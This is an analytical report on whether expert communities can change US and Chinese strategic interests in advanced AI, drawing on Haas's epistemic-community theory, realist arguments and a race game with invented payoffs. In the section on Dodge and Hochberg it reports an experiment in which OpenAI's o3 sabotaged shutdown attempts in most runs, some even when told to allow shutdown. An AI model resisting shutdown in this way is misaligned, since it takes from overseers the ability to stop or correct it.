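# Whether expert advice changes states' strategic interests in advanced AI

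## What it means for a state's interest in advanced AI to change

Advanced AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day and the more capable ones developers are trying to build. Governments see it as a source of wealth and military power, and some fear a rival will get it first. Scientists, company heads and policy analysts advise governments on how much to value it. Some warn that rushing ahead could make every country less safe, including the one in the lead. Political scientists have long debated whether such advice can change what a state wants, or whether competition between states determines this regardless. Their debate has mostly been about other technologies.

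The United States' position in September 2026 was puzzling. At a summit in Washington, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for handling AI incidents. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), describes the purpose of the dialogue as an exchange of views on "risks and benefits". The same week, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, Trump told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" because "we're leading China by a lot".

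A government that agrees to an incident channel may have changed what it wants, or only how it tries to get it. The channel helps two racing states avoid a disaster without either slowing down, so a government that wants advanced AI as much as before could agree to one. A government that has begun to have doubts but would rather not voice them could also agree. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that the two countries were discussing limits quietly while Trump rejected them in public.

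### Interests, policies, beliefs and goals

A state's *strategic interest* in advanced AI is how much security and power its government believes it gains from having more capable AI, or from having it before a rival. Trump rated that gain very high on 13 September 2026, when he said that "whoever wins with AI wins", as quoted in Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026).

A *policy* is something the government does. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese entities rent in data centres abroad, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A *belief* is anything the government takes to be true, such as Trump's claim to reporters in September that the United States was at least a year ahead of China. A *goal* is an outcome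 the government wants, such as "Lead the World in AI", the first of the top priorities listed in the website menu above the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026).

A *revision* is a change in the strategic interest itself. Many new beliefs change a state's policy without changing that interest. If intelligence analysts told the president that the American lead was two months rather than a year, he would probably spend more, tighten chip rules and speed up permits for data centres, but he would want to win at least as much as before. If he came to believe that nobody could control the next generation of systems, that would be a revision, because he would see less value in owning them.

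Advice may also lower the value a government puts on more capable AI without changing the value it puts on being first. An official can conclude that very capable AI is dangerous whoever has it and still think it worse for the rival to build it first. The American position in November 2026 resembled this. Trump, who prefers the term "super intelligence", said that "it may be too super" and announced "joint guardrails" with Xi, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). On the same day, his Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that American AI laboratories had to keep their lead.

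Officials in the same government can also disagree. According to KJZZ, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured selling American chips to China, Bessent took a harder line, and Trump acknowledged both views. For a state's interest to change, the people who decide policy have to change their view, so persuading one adviser is not enough.

In 1987, the political scientist Joseph Nye distinguished two kinds of learning in his work on how the United States and the Soviet Union had learned to live with nuclear weapons. In *simple learning*, new information changes the means a government uses but not its goals, as when a government discovers that thieves can copy its best AI models and orders better security so that it can go on racing. In *complex learning*, new information changes the goals or how the government ranks them, as when it starts to rank reliable control over its AI systems above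 being first.

Applying this to AI requires a judgement call, because leading in AI is a goal when officials write chip rules and a means when they think about national security. Experts might change a state's belief that leading in AI makes it more secure, though nobody expects them to change its desire for security. A strict reader of Nye could call that only a change of means. This report counts it as revision, because a government that gave up the belief would want something different from advanced AI.

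### Experts and rivals

Not every group of clever people with an opinion is a candidate for changing a state's interest. Haas (1992), in *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination*, described the kind of group that might. An *epistemic community* is a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to the knowledge that policy in that field requires. Its members share four things:

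- values, which give them a reason to act;
- causal beliefs about what produces the problems in their field;
- standards for judging whether a piece of knowledge is valid;
- a common policy enterprise, meaning a set of problems to which they direct their skills, presumably because they think people will be better off for it.

Researchers would meet the definition if they agreed that AI might escape human control, why it would, which experiments would show it, and that governments need to require tests before release. The signatories of an open letter might not, since they could share the worry but disagree about the causes, the evidence, and the right policy. Members need not be natural scientists, and a company's lobbying office does not qualify merely by employing some, because its staff share a commercial aim rather than a standard of evidence.

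Haas argued that such communities can help states identify their interests when officials face problems they do not understand. He complained that many scholars who explain policy by the distribution of power ignore the possibility that states learn new interests, and that few of those who mention it examine when it happens. He noted that Robert Gilpin, a member of that power-centred school, had accepted that states occasionally learn more enlightened definitions of their interests. Scholars therefore broadly agree that states can revise their interests, but disagree about how often this happens and whether it can happen between rivals.

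In *security competition*, each state treats the other's gain in power as a threat to itself. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) described the United States and China in roughly these terms, with each seeing the other as the problem. In a *security dilemma*, steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe, so the other responds in kind. Both can end up worse off even if neither is aggressive.

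The chip dispute of November 2026 partly resembled a security dilemma. Washington tightened its export limits days before a summit in Shenzhen, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. But in a pure security dilemma neither side intends the harm, whereas limits on a rival's chips are meant to hold the rival back.

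### A five-level test

Nobody can observe a government's interest directly, so it has to be inferred from the government's conduct. The scale below was devised for this report and is not an established measure. It ranks signs that a government has changed its mind by how much a government would dislike showing them if it had not.

1. Officials speak differently about AI.
2. New bodies study or test AI.
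3. Rules bind the state's own developers.
4. The state gives up speed or capability at a real cost to itself.
5. The restraint holds when the rival gains ground, or when the government changes.

A change in what officials say is weak evidence that a state's interest has changed, because officials can easily change their statements and take them back. On 24 September 2026 Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too, as quoted in Reuters' *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026). Two days later he likened fears about the technology to "hoaxes", according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). By 20 November he was worrying aloud that it was too super. Eight weeks of remarks are too little evidence to conclude that the US had three different strategic interests. Public statements can also hide an interest. If Roytburg is right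 about the quiet talks, Trump's public line in September made his government look less interested in limits than it was.

New bodies are slightly better evidence, since they take money and staff. But a government that badly wants advanced AI also needs to test whether its systems work, whether an enemy could sabotage them and what a rival's models can do. A testing institute is therefore about equally useful to a racing state and a cautious one. A government can also set one up to put off a harder decision, so creating one does not show that anyone has changed their mind. Such bodies are still worth watching because they may later cause revision. They give experts a permanent place near the people who decide, and Haas thought that experts who gain bureaucratic power in this way can make their influence last.

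The Trump–Xi agreements by themselves sit at these two lower levels. The dialogue and the incident channel are new bodies, or the beginnings of them, though Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel. In Shenzhen the two presidents also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. That pledge could reach a higher level if it became a binding rule that slowed down weapons either side wanted. But neither government has explained how it will work, as Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, and for now it is speech. Bessent said the pledge had "nothing to do with competition", which is close to the definition of simple learning.

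Rules that bind a state's own developers are stronger evidence that its interest has changed, though a government may pass them to protect consumers or to make people trust the product. Giving up speed or capability is harder to attribute to other motives, provided that the loss is real and falls on the state's own AI effort. American chip controls do not meet this condition because they slow China's AI effort, although they may reduce American chipmakers' sales. A promise to forgo a system that nobody was planning to build would not meet it either.

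The top level addresses the two most likely reasons restraint would be shallow. A state may hold back only because it feels comfortably ahead, in which case its restraint will end when it loses that lead. Or it may hold back because one leader happens to care, and then the next election or succession ends the restraint.

The test has two weaknesses. First, it can miss a revision, because a government might come to think the race is a mistake but keep racing for fear of what the other side will do. From outside, it would look the same as a government that had learned nothing, and only private papers or later testimony could reveal the difference. A low score is therefore not proof that no revision happened. Second, the scale measures only movement towards restraint. Experts can also persuade a government to want AI *more*, and the signs of that are new spending, crash programmes and a readiness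 to drop rules that stand in the way.

### The problem of cause

Expert advice may have little to do with a government's climb up the scale, even when the climb follows the advice. A new government may have taken office with different views. A shocking event may have frightened officials who had ignored the same experts for years. Companies may have lobbied for a rule that suits them, or voters may have demanded one.

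Trump's "joint guardrails" show how hard it can be to tell why a state's position changed. On 12 September Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down, and other companies' heads publicly agreed. Ten weeks later Trump, who had insisted that regulation would help China, announced shared limits with China. By then, KJZZ reported, growing technology outages had led him to replace the White House cyber director, and voters in both parties had shown opposition to unchecked data-centre growth. His party had just suffered losses in the midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. He may also have wanted something to announce after a trip that produced few concrete results.

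Timing is the easiest evidence to get. The day after Amodei's appeal, Trump blamed the warnings on "negative forces" and said they concerned "things that won't happen", the Associated Press reported. His language softened only after the outages and the election, so advice alone looks like a poor explanation for when he changed his position, though it may still explain part of the position he adopted. Officials can learn from a shock that something is wrong, but they rarely learn from it what to do, and Haas expected decision makers facing that kind of uncertainty to seek expert help. Experts may also have alarmed voters, who then alarmed the president. The effect of a change of government is easier to test. If experts gave the same advice before and after an election and the policy changed only afterwards, the election is the better explanation.

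Records of who briefed whom can provide better evidence of expert influence than dates can. In September Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, expected officials who oversee cyber and technology policy to meet that week on the next steps. Minutes showing which experts spoke and what they proposed would help far more than knowing only that the meeting took place, because researchers could compare the proposals with the later policy. But governments tend to keep such papers closed for decades. The records would also have to show what kind of adviser was in the room. Amodei is an AI expert who also heads a company with rivals, and a slowdown would affect those rivals too, so it is hard to separate his advice from his firm's lobbying.

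Officials' stated reasons are easier to give and deserve more suspicion. When reporters asked Trump whether the industry should slow down, he answered that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way. This is direct evidence that rivalry mattered to him, or at least that he thought it was a good reason to give in public. A stated reason is stronger evidence when the speaker gives it in private, repeats it to audiences who would prefer a different one, or loses something by giving it.

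The remaining method is comparison. Haas and his co-authors compared officials' beliefs and behaviour in one country over time, and also compared countries where an expert community was active with countries where it was not. The second comparison isolates the effect of the advice. Comparing states that received the *same* advice shows how much everything else matters. In September 2026 Xi and Trump were responding to the same public warnings from Silicon Valley. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* reports that Xi said AI should remain "always under human control" while Trump resisted curbs. If the warnings alone determined their positions, the two should have sounded more alike. But Trump himself said China was behind, and a state that is behind has an obvious reason to want limits on the one ahead, so Xi's openness to limits needn't mean that the experts had persuaded him. States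 outside the two-power race make a cleaner comparison, because they hear much the same experts but have no lead to defend or gap to close.

There are three competing explanations for the evidence. The first is that experts teach states what their interests are, especially when officials face a problem they do not understand. The second is that rivalry determines states' interests regardless of what experts say, because no government will value the lead in AI any less while a rival might take it. The third is that expert advice has increased states' interest in advanced AI by convincing governments that the technology is powerful enough to be worth racing for.

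## The view that experts teach states what their interests are

Leaders who face a hard technical problem often do not know what would be good for their country. Haas complained that most theories of international politics presume that a state's interests, and the best way to pursue them, are clear. But a government facing a problem for the first time has no settled interest in it. Somebody has to explain the problem, and the explanation shapes what the government ends up wanting.

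People who hold this view accept that states pursue power and wealth, but think that states also try to reduce uncertainty and that the distribution of power usually leaves a government with several sensible options. Experts matter because they influence which of those options the government considers sensible.

### From uncertainty to a new interest

The process begins when leaders are uncertain because their success depends on what other states choose, or because an action would have many consequences that they can only partly estimate. Haas's examples were how to avoid nuclear destruction and how to respond to a suspected threat to the ozone layer. He argued that leaders in such cases need experts to explain how some physical or social process works and what would probably follow from acting on it, rather than a guess about other governments' intentions.

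Governments have both kinds of doubt about AI. They are unsure whether China would keep to a limit, which is a question about intentions on which AI researchers have no special authority. They are also unsure whether anybody could control a much more capable system. Researchers have a strong claim to officials' attention on that question because it concerns how a process works. This theory implies that if experts change a state's interest in advanced AI, they will do it mainly by changing officials' beliefs about control, and much less their beliefs about the rival.

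Leaders facing uncertainty do not always turn to experts, because they may not notice how little they understand. Haas thought it often takes a crisis to break an institution's habits, although a scientific finding can have the same effect if it reaches the news. The experts then explain causes and effects. They may tell leaders directly what their interests are, or point out features of the problem that help leaders work this out for themselves.

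Experts also narrow the options officials consider. Haas borrowed the economist Herbert Simon's observation that organisations tend to settle for an acceptable option instead of examining every one, which gives power to whoever draws up the shortlist. An official who has only ever asked how fast to build AI will compare speeds, but if an adviser convinces him that nobody could control a certain kind of system, he will also consider not building it.

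Advice loses influence unless the advisers stay, so Haas put great weight on experts taking posts in ministries, regulators and international secretariats. Governments had been creating many such posts, and 118 countries set up agencies for the environment and natural resources between 1972 and 1982. Officials whom the experts persuade in one state can then influence other states. The bodies that experts help to build may also sustain cooperation after the powerful states behind it can no longer compel it. If that is right, these bodies could help restraint last long enough to reach the top of the five-level test.

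Adler and Haas (1992), in *Epistemic Communities, World Order, and the Creation of a Reflective Research Program*, described the same process as a kind of evolution with four stages:

- *innovation*, when a community frames a problem and proposes a way of dealing with it;
- *diffusion*, when its members carry the proposal to other countries;
- *selection*, when governments adopt some proposals and drop others, with the experts pushing for theirs;
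- *persistence*, when institutions that the experts helped to create keep the idea alive.

State power matters again at the selection stage. Adler and Haas accepted that a new international order may depend on how far states put their power behind the practices that experts propose. The US-China incident channel, whoever first proposed it, has reached that stage, but it is too early to tell whether it will persist.

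One objection is that leaders consult experts to get cover for what they meant to do anyway. Haas conceded much of this. Leaders may want advice that justifies a policy, or someone to share the blame if it fails. They may also ask for more statistics to put off a decision until it is someone else's responsibility. Some contributors to his volume presumed that leaders defer to anyone with credible technical knowledge, while others presumed that leaders defer only when the advice serves ends they already had. Haas replied that experts invited for political reasons sometimes move policy in a direction the leader never intended. That can happen, but showing that it did requires a detailed case study.

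### The Mediterranean and the ozone layer

In the 1970s the countries around the Mediterranean, some of them enemies, agreed on a plan to control pollution of the sea. Haas studied the plan in a 1989 article and a 1990 book. He compared governments' policies over time, and compared governments in which ecological scientists were influential with those in which they had little influence. He found that the plan gave the scientists standing at home, which they used to move their governments towards stricter controls, and that the governments they persuaded became the plan's strongest supporters. In his account, the scientists changed what some states wanted.

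Adler and Haas noted, however, that the ecologists had written a programme rich enough for other groups to benefit from supporting it. Other natural scientists joined them but shared only some of their beliefs and values. Some supporters may therefore have backed the plan for what it offered them, without changing how they saw the sea.

In the ozone case, scientists unexpectedly found evidence that chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. In 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to cut their use. Haas traced how, in the years between, a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials gathered evidence, took it to governments and producers, and helped write the rules. He concluded that the network had affected the timing and strictness of the rules, mainly by influencing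 the United States and DuPont, the largest producer. He also found that atmospheric scientists employed in industry had stood by their findings even when these went against their company's immediate economic needs, which is hard to explain if experts simply repeat what their employers want.

Both cases concern the environment, and so do many of those that followed. Dunlop (2011), in *Epistemic Communities*, reviewed two decades of research and found environmental case studies by far the most common. This is a serious problem for applying the theory to AI. A thinner ozone layer harms every country and gives none an advantage in war. A state that gave up chlorofluorocarbons lost some money, but it did not become easier to defeat. Enemies could clean up the same sea because cleaner water strengthened neither against the other. A government that gives up a lead in AI, however, may fear that it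 is strengthening its rival.

Defenders can point to the 1992 volume's studies of other subjects, which include nuclear arms control, whaling, food aid, bank regulation and trade. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) retold the volume's study of trade in services. At first, governments did not speak of services as something that countries trade, and they had an entrenched preference for protecting their own industries. A network of specialists persuaded them that they would benefit from opening up, and services entered the world trade negotiations. This looks like a real change in an economic interest. But Haas concluded from the volume's study of the economic settlement after the Second World War that experts' shared views prevailed only in areas away from the main political fights.

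There are fewer cases about security. In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler (1992) credited an American expert community with spreading the idea of arms control behind the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. This is the only founding case that involved two armed rivals. Cross added the case of a committee of three-star generals and admirals who advise the European Union. She reported that when their governments send firm instructions that would break an existing consensus, senior officers often stay away and let a deputy read them out. They plainly feel some loyalty to the group. But their countries are partners, and none of them fears that another will use the committee's advice against it.

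Machoň (2023), in *The Influence of Epistemic Communities on International Political Negotiations*, applied the theory to space, where rival powers have to deal with each other. He credited non-governmental space associations with getting orbital debris onto the agenda of a United Nations committee, and an intergovernmental expert body with shaping the guidelines the committee later adopted. Debris resembles pollution in that it threatens every country with satellites, whichever country produced it.

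Machoň's test also shows how easily a researcher can credit experts with influence because they got the decision they wanted. He required that the experts form a real community, that uncertainty create a demand for their advice, that they put the subject on the agenda, and that the eventual decision match their wishes. A case could meet these conditions even if the committee making the decision had agreed with the experts all along. Haas required more evidence. He said researchers should establish who belonged to the community and what its members believed, follow what they did at each point, identify the credible outcomes that their influence ruled out, and consider other explanations for what leaders did.

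He called this work "straightforward but painstaking", and few scholars have done it. Dunlop counted 638 works from 54 disciplines that cite his introduction, but found that scholars who cite it rarely check whether a group shares the four kinds of belief in his definition. More often they use the term loosely for any experts who advise a government. The theory therefore has far less evidence than its fame suggests. Cross wanted scholars to compare communities with one another and to study failures too, which would help because studies of successes alone cannot show how often experts fail.

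### Learning that need not be an improvement

If experts change a government's beliefs, whether the government has learned depends on how one defines learning, and scholars have defined it differently.

Levy (1994), in *Learning and foreign policy*, gives a less demanding definition of learning than Nye's complex learning. He defines it as a change in a person's beliefs, or in how confidently the person holds them, that comes from observing and interpreting experience. The new belief may be worse than the old one. It may also never affect policy, because a leader who has changed his mind still needs the support of ministers, officials and legislators.

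Levy's examples show why he did not treat learning as progress. Harry Truman in Korea, Anthony Eden at Suez, John Kennedy in the Cuban missile crisis and Lyndon Johnson in Vietnam all invoked the lesson of Munich, the 1938 agreement that failed to satisfy Hitler. They faced very different adversaries, and Eden's intervention ended in a humiliating withdrawal. One president might conclude from the nuclear age that the first country to build a decisive weapon wins, and another that both sides came close to destroying themselves. Both would have learned in Levy's sense. Haas took a similar position about experts, since he wanted to explain their influence, not judge whether they were right.

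Leaders also seem to learn from a narrow range of events. *Learning, Realism, and Alliances (1994)* tested a theory of learning on the alliances that small powers chose in the twentieth century. According to the theory, governments tend to learn only from events with a very large impact, such as great wars and depressions, and they draw simple lessons about which policies work and which fail. This is a problem for AI experts, because their gravest warnings concern something that has not happened. Even after a disaster, a government might learn only that a particular safeguard failed, when experts had a much broader explanation of the cause. The mechanism in Haas's theory works only if leaders ask for that explanation.

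*Learning to Learn*, which Peter Haas wrote with his father, Ernst, distinguishes between adapting and learning in organisations (Haas and Haas 1995). An organisation *adapts* when it changes its routines without re-examining its beliefs about cause and effect. It *learns* when it redefines the problem it is working on, using knowledge that the relevant experts agree on. This distinction is close to Nye's. An AI testing institute is adapting if it adds a new test each time a model does something unexpected. It would be learning if it concluded that officials could not get the information they needed from tests of this kind, and then changed what it was trying to do.

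Haas and Haas thought learning was rare, and most of the organisations they considered had only adapted. They gave two reasons that bear on AI. An idea needs the backing of a coalition of the most powerful states, and the votes of many weak states are not enough. Experts' agreement on an idea also hardly ever survives once the idea passes to other people. They guessed that an international order built on such knowledge might stay stable for perhaps a decade. For advanced AI, a coalition of the most powerful states would have to include the United States and China. Even the view of the scholars most sympathetic to expert influence therefore implies that an international body cannot learn much about AI until these two rivals agree.

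### Cohesion and self-interest

If experts sometimes change states' interests and often fail to, something has to explain the difference. Cross thought earlier scholars had looked too much at circumstances outside the group. Communities vary in strength, she argued, and those that hold together well are more persuasive, because governments find it easier to trust professionals who speak with one voice. She proposed four things to look for:

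- how demanding the group's selection and training are;
- how often its members meet, and how well they get to know each other;
- whether they share norms for conducting and settling arguments;
- whether they identify with one another.

By this measure an open letter says little about cohesion, however many people sign it, because the signatories need never have met.

Cross offered this as a hypothesis for others to test, and her evidence has limits. The European officers told her that they reach consensus easily, but people can misjudge why their own group gets its way. The American arms controllers also fit the hypothesis poorly. Adler found that they were several factions with enough common ground to unite against their intellectual and policy rivals. They still had a large effect, so a community may not need to be very cohesive if its opponents give it a reason to unite.

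*Faculti's Epistemic Communities of Practice (2023)* reports that Adler now considers the whole programme pioneering but incomplete, because it neglected how knowledge and power relate to practice, roughly what people in an organisation habitually do. Cross had already resisted an earlier version of this argument, saying that "practice" can cover almost anything from war to office routine and draws attention away from the people involved.

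Cross reports that the political scientist Ronald Krebs doubted the motives of these communities' members, who may be pursuing their careers or expressing their own country's strategic interest in technical language. Dunlop describes a survey that provides some evidence for this. It found that the policy preferences of nuclear scientists in the United States and the European Union depended partly on their left-right politics and national context. If the same holds for AI, an American expert and a Chinese expert might give their governments different advice based on the same evidence.

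Haas accepted that society shapes experts' views but denied that it shapes them all in the same direction, and the industry scientists in the ozone case are evidence for his view. He also argued that members of a genuine epistemic community would withdraw from a policy debate if new findings undermined their beliefs about causes, whereas an interest group would carry on. But the definition guarantees part of this result, because a group that carried on would no longer count as an epistemic community.

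The worry is stronger in AI than it was for ozone because so many of the experts work for the companies that sell the product. A researcher who warns of danger may be trying to protect the public, but may also be making the employer's technology sound powerful or asking for rules that smaller competitors could not afford. The best evidence that such a warning is sincere is that the advice hurts the adviser's own firm, as Haas found in the ozone case.

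### AI researchers as an expert community

Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, made an early attempt to apply the theory to AI. He worked at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and was close to the people he was assessing. His "AI community" was broad, taking in campaigners and some other technology workers as well as researchers, mostly in the United States and Europe. He thought that it had the shared beliefs, standards and policy aims that the definition requires, and he judged its prospects by five conditions for influence:

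1. The issue is uncertain and politically prominent.
2. The experts have access to decision makers and understand them.
3. The field offers respected numerical data, and the experts' aims fit the norms of existing institutions.
4. The experts act early, or on technical stages of policy.
5. They are credible, and more united than their competitors.

Belfield took these from Cross, who had compiled them from other scholars' work and did not agree with all of it. In particular, she doubted that experts gain more influence when uncertainty is greater, because uncertainty is normal in world politics.

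In 2020 Belfield thought that all five conditions broadly favoured AI researchers. His main example was the campaign against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. About 4,500 AI and robotics researchers had signed an open letter about these weapons. Diplomats were discussing them at the United Nations but had not agreed on a ban, and military research continued. On the five-level test, this is a change in what officials discuss and where they meet, but it falls short of binding rules.

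Belfield expected AI to stay politically prominent, though he thought the sense of crisis might fade as the subject became less new. By late 2026 the American and Chinese presidents were negotiating about it. Their involvement may reduce experts' influence. Haas noted that earlier studies had found that informal links between officials of different governments weakened as an issue became prominent and top leaders took it over.

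Researchers' access has lasted too, as Belfield predicted, but the experts with the easiest access now tend to run companies. Critics of the theory, including Krebs and David Toke, had long complained that it assumes experts have access to power. Trump's quick dismissal of Amodei's appeal for a slowdown suggests the further problem that a leader can hear the advice and still reject it.

The condition about data and norms looks harder to meet than it did in 2020. Belfield could cite respected statistics on how often machine-learning systems make mistakes or show bias, but he pointed out that nobody would have statistics on the harm autonomous weapons do to people until armies used them. Similarly, warnings that people may lose control of future systems can draw only on indirect evidence from experiments on today's. Experts may still persuade policymakers without such data. The arms controllers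 could reason only from hypothetical nuclear wars, yet according to Cross, policymakers treated their theory as if it were proven. The clash of norms is a bigger obstacle, because advice to slow down directly conflicts with the White House's aim of leading in AI.

Belfield expected researchers' opportunities for influence to shrink but not disappear, because the terms of debate would become harder to change while new capabilities kept raising new problems. In Washington, the debate does seem to have settled on the idea of a race, but technical questions remain open. For instance, the two governments will need help from people who understand AI systems to decide when to use the new incident channel. Experts could greatly influence that decision without changing how much either state wants advanced AI.

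Belfield left open whether the community would stay united. AI experts have since disagreed publicly about how dangerous the technology is and what governments should do. The company heads who endorsed Amodei's appeal briefly agreed about the pace of their industry, but such agreement among competitors is not the cohesion that Cross had in mind.

Belfield gave bargaining power as much weight as persuasion in explaining the community's successes, since AI researchers were scarce and companies needed them. In 2018 some 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon AI project, and within months Google announced that it would not renew the contract. This fits an objection by the negotiation scholar James Sebenius in the 1992 volume, that experts often win by building coalitions and bargaining like everyone else. The employees changed what Google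 was willing to sell, but the Pentagon could still want the technology as much as before and look for another supplier.

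## The view that rivalry decides, whatever experts say

No authority stands above states to protect them or to punish a government that breaks its word. Political scientists call this condition *anarchy*, and the realist school builds its theory on it. Each government has to look after its own survival, so it has to care how strong it is compared with any state that might attack or coerce it. A deal that benefits both sides can still worry a government if its rival would benefit more. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) starts from this premise and holds that states try to preserve their relative power to protect themselves, whether or not they want to dominate anyone.

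Realists argue that a leader will ignore expert advice to hold back on AI unless he believes that rival states are holding back too. Suppose researchers persuade a president that the next generation of AI is dangerous. If he slows down and a rival doesn't, his country still faces most of the danger and is weaker as well. Realists can point to Harry Truman, who approved work on the hydrogen bomb in 1950 although his leading scientific advisers had opposed it.

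The argument becomes stronger if coming second would be disastrous. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine" that some experts hold. On this view, AI will soon do AI research itself, so even a small lead will keep growing. The leader will then use its AI to develop weapons that can easily disable any opponent. A government that believes this will see losing the race as similar to losing a war. The doctrine also assumes that the winner can control the AI it has built, which other experts doubt.

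When realists say that rivalry decides, they might mean that experts cannot change what a state wants, because its rivals determine that. Or they might mean that experts can change what a state wants, but the state cannot safely pursue it. Only the first claim denies that experts can change a state's strategic interests. Much of the evidence for realism supports only the second claim.

### Sidelined experts and untrustworthy rivals

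Kalish's thesis, *Existential Risk* (2025), applied Haas's theory to the AI safety movement in the United States and China between 2015 and 2024. Kalish asked why a coalition of researchers and campaigners from several countries had not gained lasting influence in either the United States or China. He concluded that the movement had many features of an epistemic community but that great-power competition had sidelined it. The Biden administration was open to safety regulation at first, but political fragmentation, pressure to deregulate and a renewed emphasis on strategic uses of AI then prevailed. The Chinese state backed principles of AI ethics and gave experts a place in its institutions, but put ideological conformity and national security first.

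Kalish studied the two countries that matter most, but because they were competing with each other, comparing them cannot show how the same experts would have fared without a rival. Some of the obstacles he lists also have other likely causes. American politicians who dislike regulation might have resisted AI rules even if China had no AI industry, and the Chinese Communist Party wanted ideological conformity long before chatbots existed. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that safety had become a possible priority for Chinese policy, but that it came second to faster economic growth, which a government can want for reasons unrelated to the United States.

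Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that the United States should refuse limits on AI even if China offers them. They think China favours such limits for two reasons. American institutions would enforce a treaty at home, while the Communist Party would make sure nobody enforced it in China. China is also behind in the most capable models and the chips that run them, so it would gain if everyone else slowed down. They cite Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet Union's record on nuclear agreements as precedents.

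They add that inspectors would have nothing to count, as they do with missiles, because one AI model can draft a contract, write a fraudulent email and design a protein on the same day. They want the United States to deny China chips, manufacturing tools, cloud access and talent, and to build its own systems as fast as possible. According to their footnote, Anthropic's model Claude wrote most of the section containing the inspection argument, and the two then edited it. The argument may still be right, but its factual claims deserve an independent check.

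Their alternative to a treaty also depends on knowing where the chips are. They describe an alleged scheme to disguise the destination of servers containing restricted chips, and at least eleven Chinese entities that sought access to such chips through cloud services. If the United States cannot track chips well enough to verify a treaty, it will also have trouble enforcing an embargo. But an embargo can tolerate more leaks, because every chip it stops slows the rival, whereas undetected cheating on a treaty could leave the honest side behind.

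Dodge and Hochberg take the danger of losing control of AI seriously. They cite an experiment by the research group Palisade in which OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged an attempt to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 runs when it had been told to allow the shutdown. They conclude that it is very important to control the spread of such systems, but they also recommend that the United States build them faster. That recommendation makes sense only if American racing adds little to the danger that Chinese racing would create anyway, and Dodge and Hochberg do not estimate how much it adds.

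### An illustrative game

A simple game shows why that missing estimate matters. The numbers are invented, and the game is an illustration rather than a forecast. Two states each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to race towards more capable AI or to hold back. If no catastrophe happens, the payoffs are as follows:

- if both hold back, each gets 3;
- if one races alone, it gets 5 and the other gets 0;
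- if both race, each gets 1.

A catastrophe replaces these payoffs with a loss of 20 for each state. Its probability is zero if both states hold back, *p* if one races, and *q* if both race. The average payoff from a choice is the ordinary payoff times the chance of avoiding catastrophe, minus 20 times the chance of catastrophe.

| What one state gets | *p* = 0.02, *q* = 0.03 | *p* = 0.10, *q* = 0.12 | *p* = 0.10, *q* = 0.15 |
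|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races, rival holds back | 0.98 × 5 − 0.02 × 20 = 4.50 | 0.90 × 5 − 0.10 × 20 = 2.50 | 0.90 × 5 − 0.10 × 20 = 2.50 |
| It holds back, rival races | 0.98 × 0 − 0.02 × 20 = −0.40 | 0.90 × 0 − 0.10 × 20 = −2.00 | 0.90 × 0 − 0.10 × 20 = −2.00 |
| Both race | 0.97 × 1 − 0.03 × 20 = 0.37 | 0.88 × 1 − 0.12 × 20 = −1.52 | 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 20 = −2.15 |

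When *p* is 0.02 and *q* is 0.03, racing is best whatever the rival does. It yields 4.50 rather than 3 if the rival holds back, and 0.37 rather than −0.40 if the rival races. Both states therefore race and get 0.37 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*, and realists have this situation in mind. Neither state can rely on the other's promise to hold back unless something makes breaking the promise worse for that state than keeping it.

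When *p* is 0.10 and *q* is 0.12, each state does best by copying the other. If its rival holds back, a state gets 3 by also holding back and 2.50 by racing. If its rival races, it gets −2.00 by holding back and −1.52 by racing. The states could therefore both hold back or both race, though each would prefer that both hold back.

When *p* is 0.10 and *q* is 0.15, holding back is best whatever the rival does. If the rival races, holding back yields −2.00 and racing yields −2.15. Neither state would need a treaty to stop it from racing.

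A state whose rival is racing faces a risk *p* of catastrophe whatever it does. Its own choice only determines whether that risk rises to *q*. If *p* is 0.10, holding back becomes the better choice once *q* exceeds about 0.143, an increase of a little over four percentage points. The total risk matters much less than the increase. If *p* were 0.30 and *q* were 0.31, racing would still be rational despite the nearly one-in-three chance of catastrophe, because it would yield −5.51 and holding back −6.00.

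To give a government a reason to hold back alone, an expert has to show both that AI is dangerous and that a second state in the race would make the danger much worse. Whether it would depends on where the danger comes from. If each state's project had an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance with two projects would be 19 per cent, and holding back would clearly be better. But if only the project that finished first could cause a catastrophe, a second project would add danger mainly by making both states hurry.

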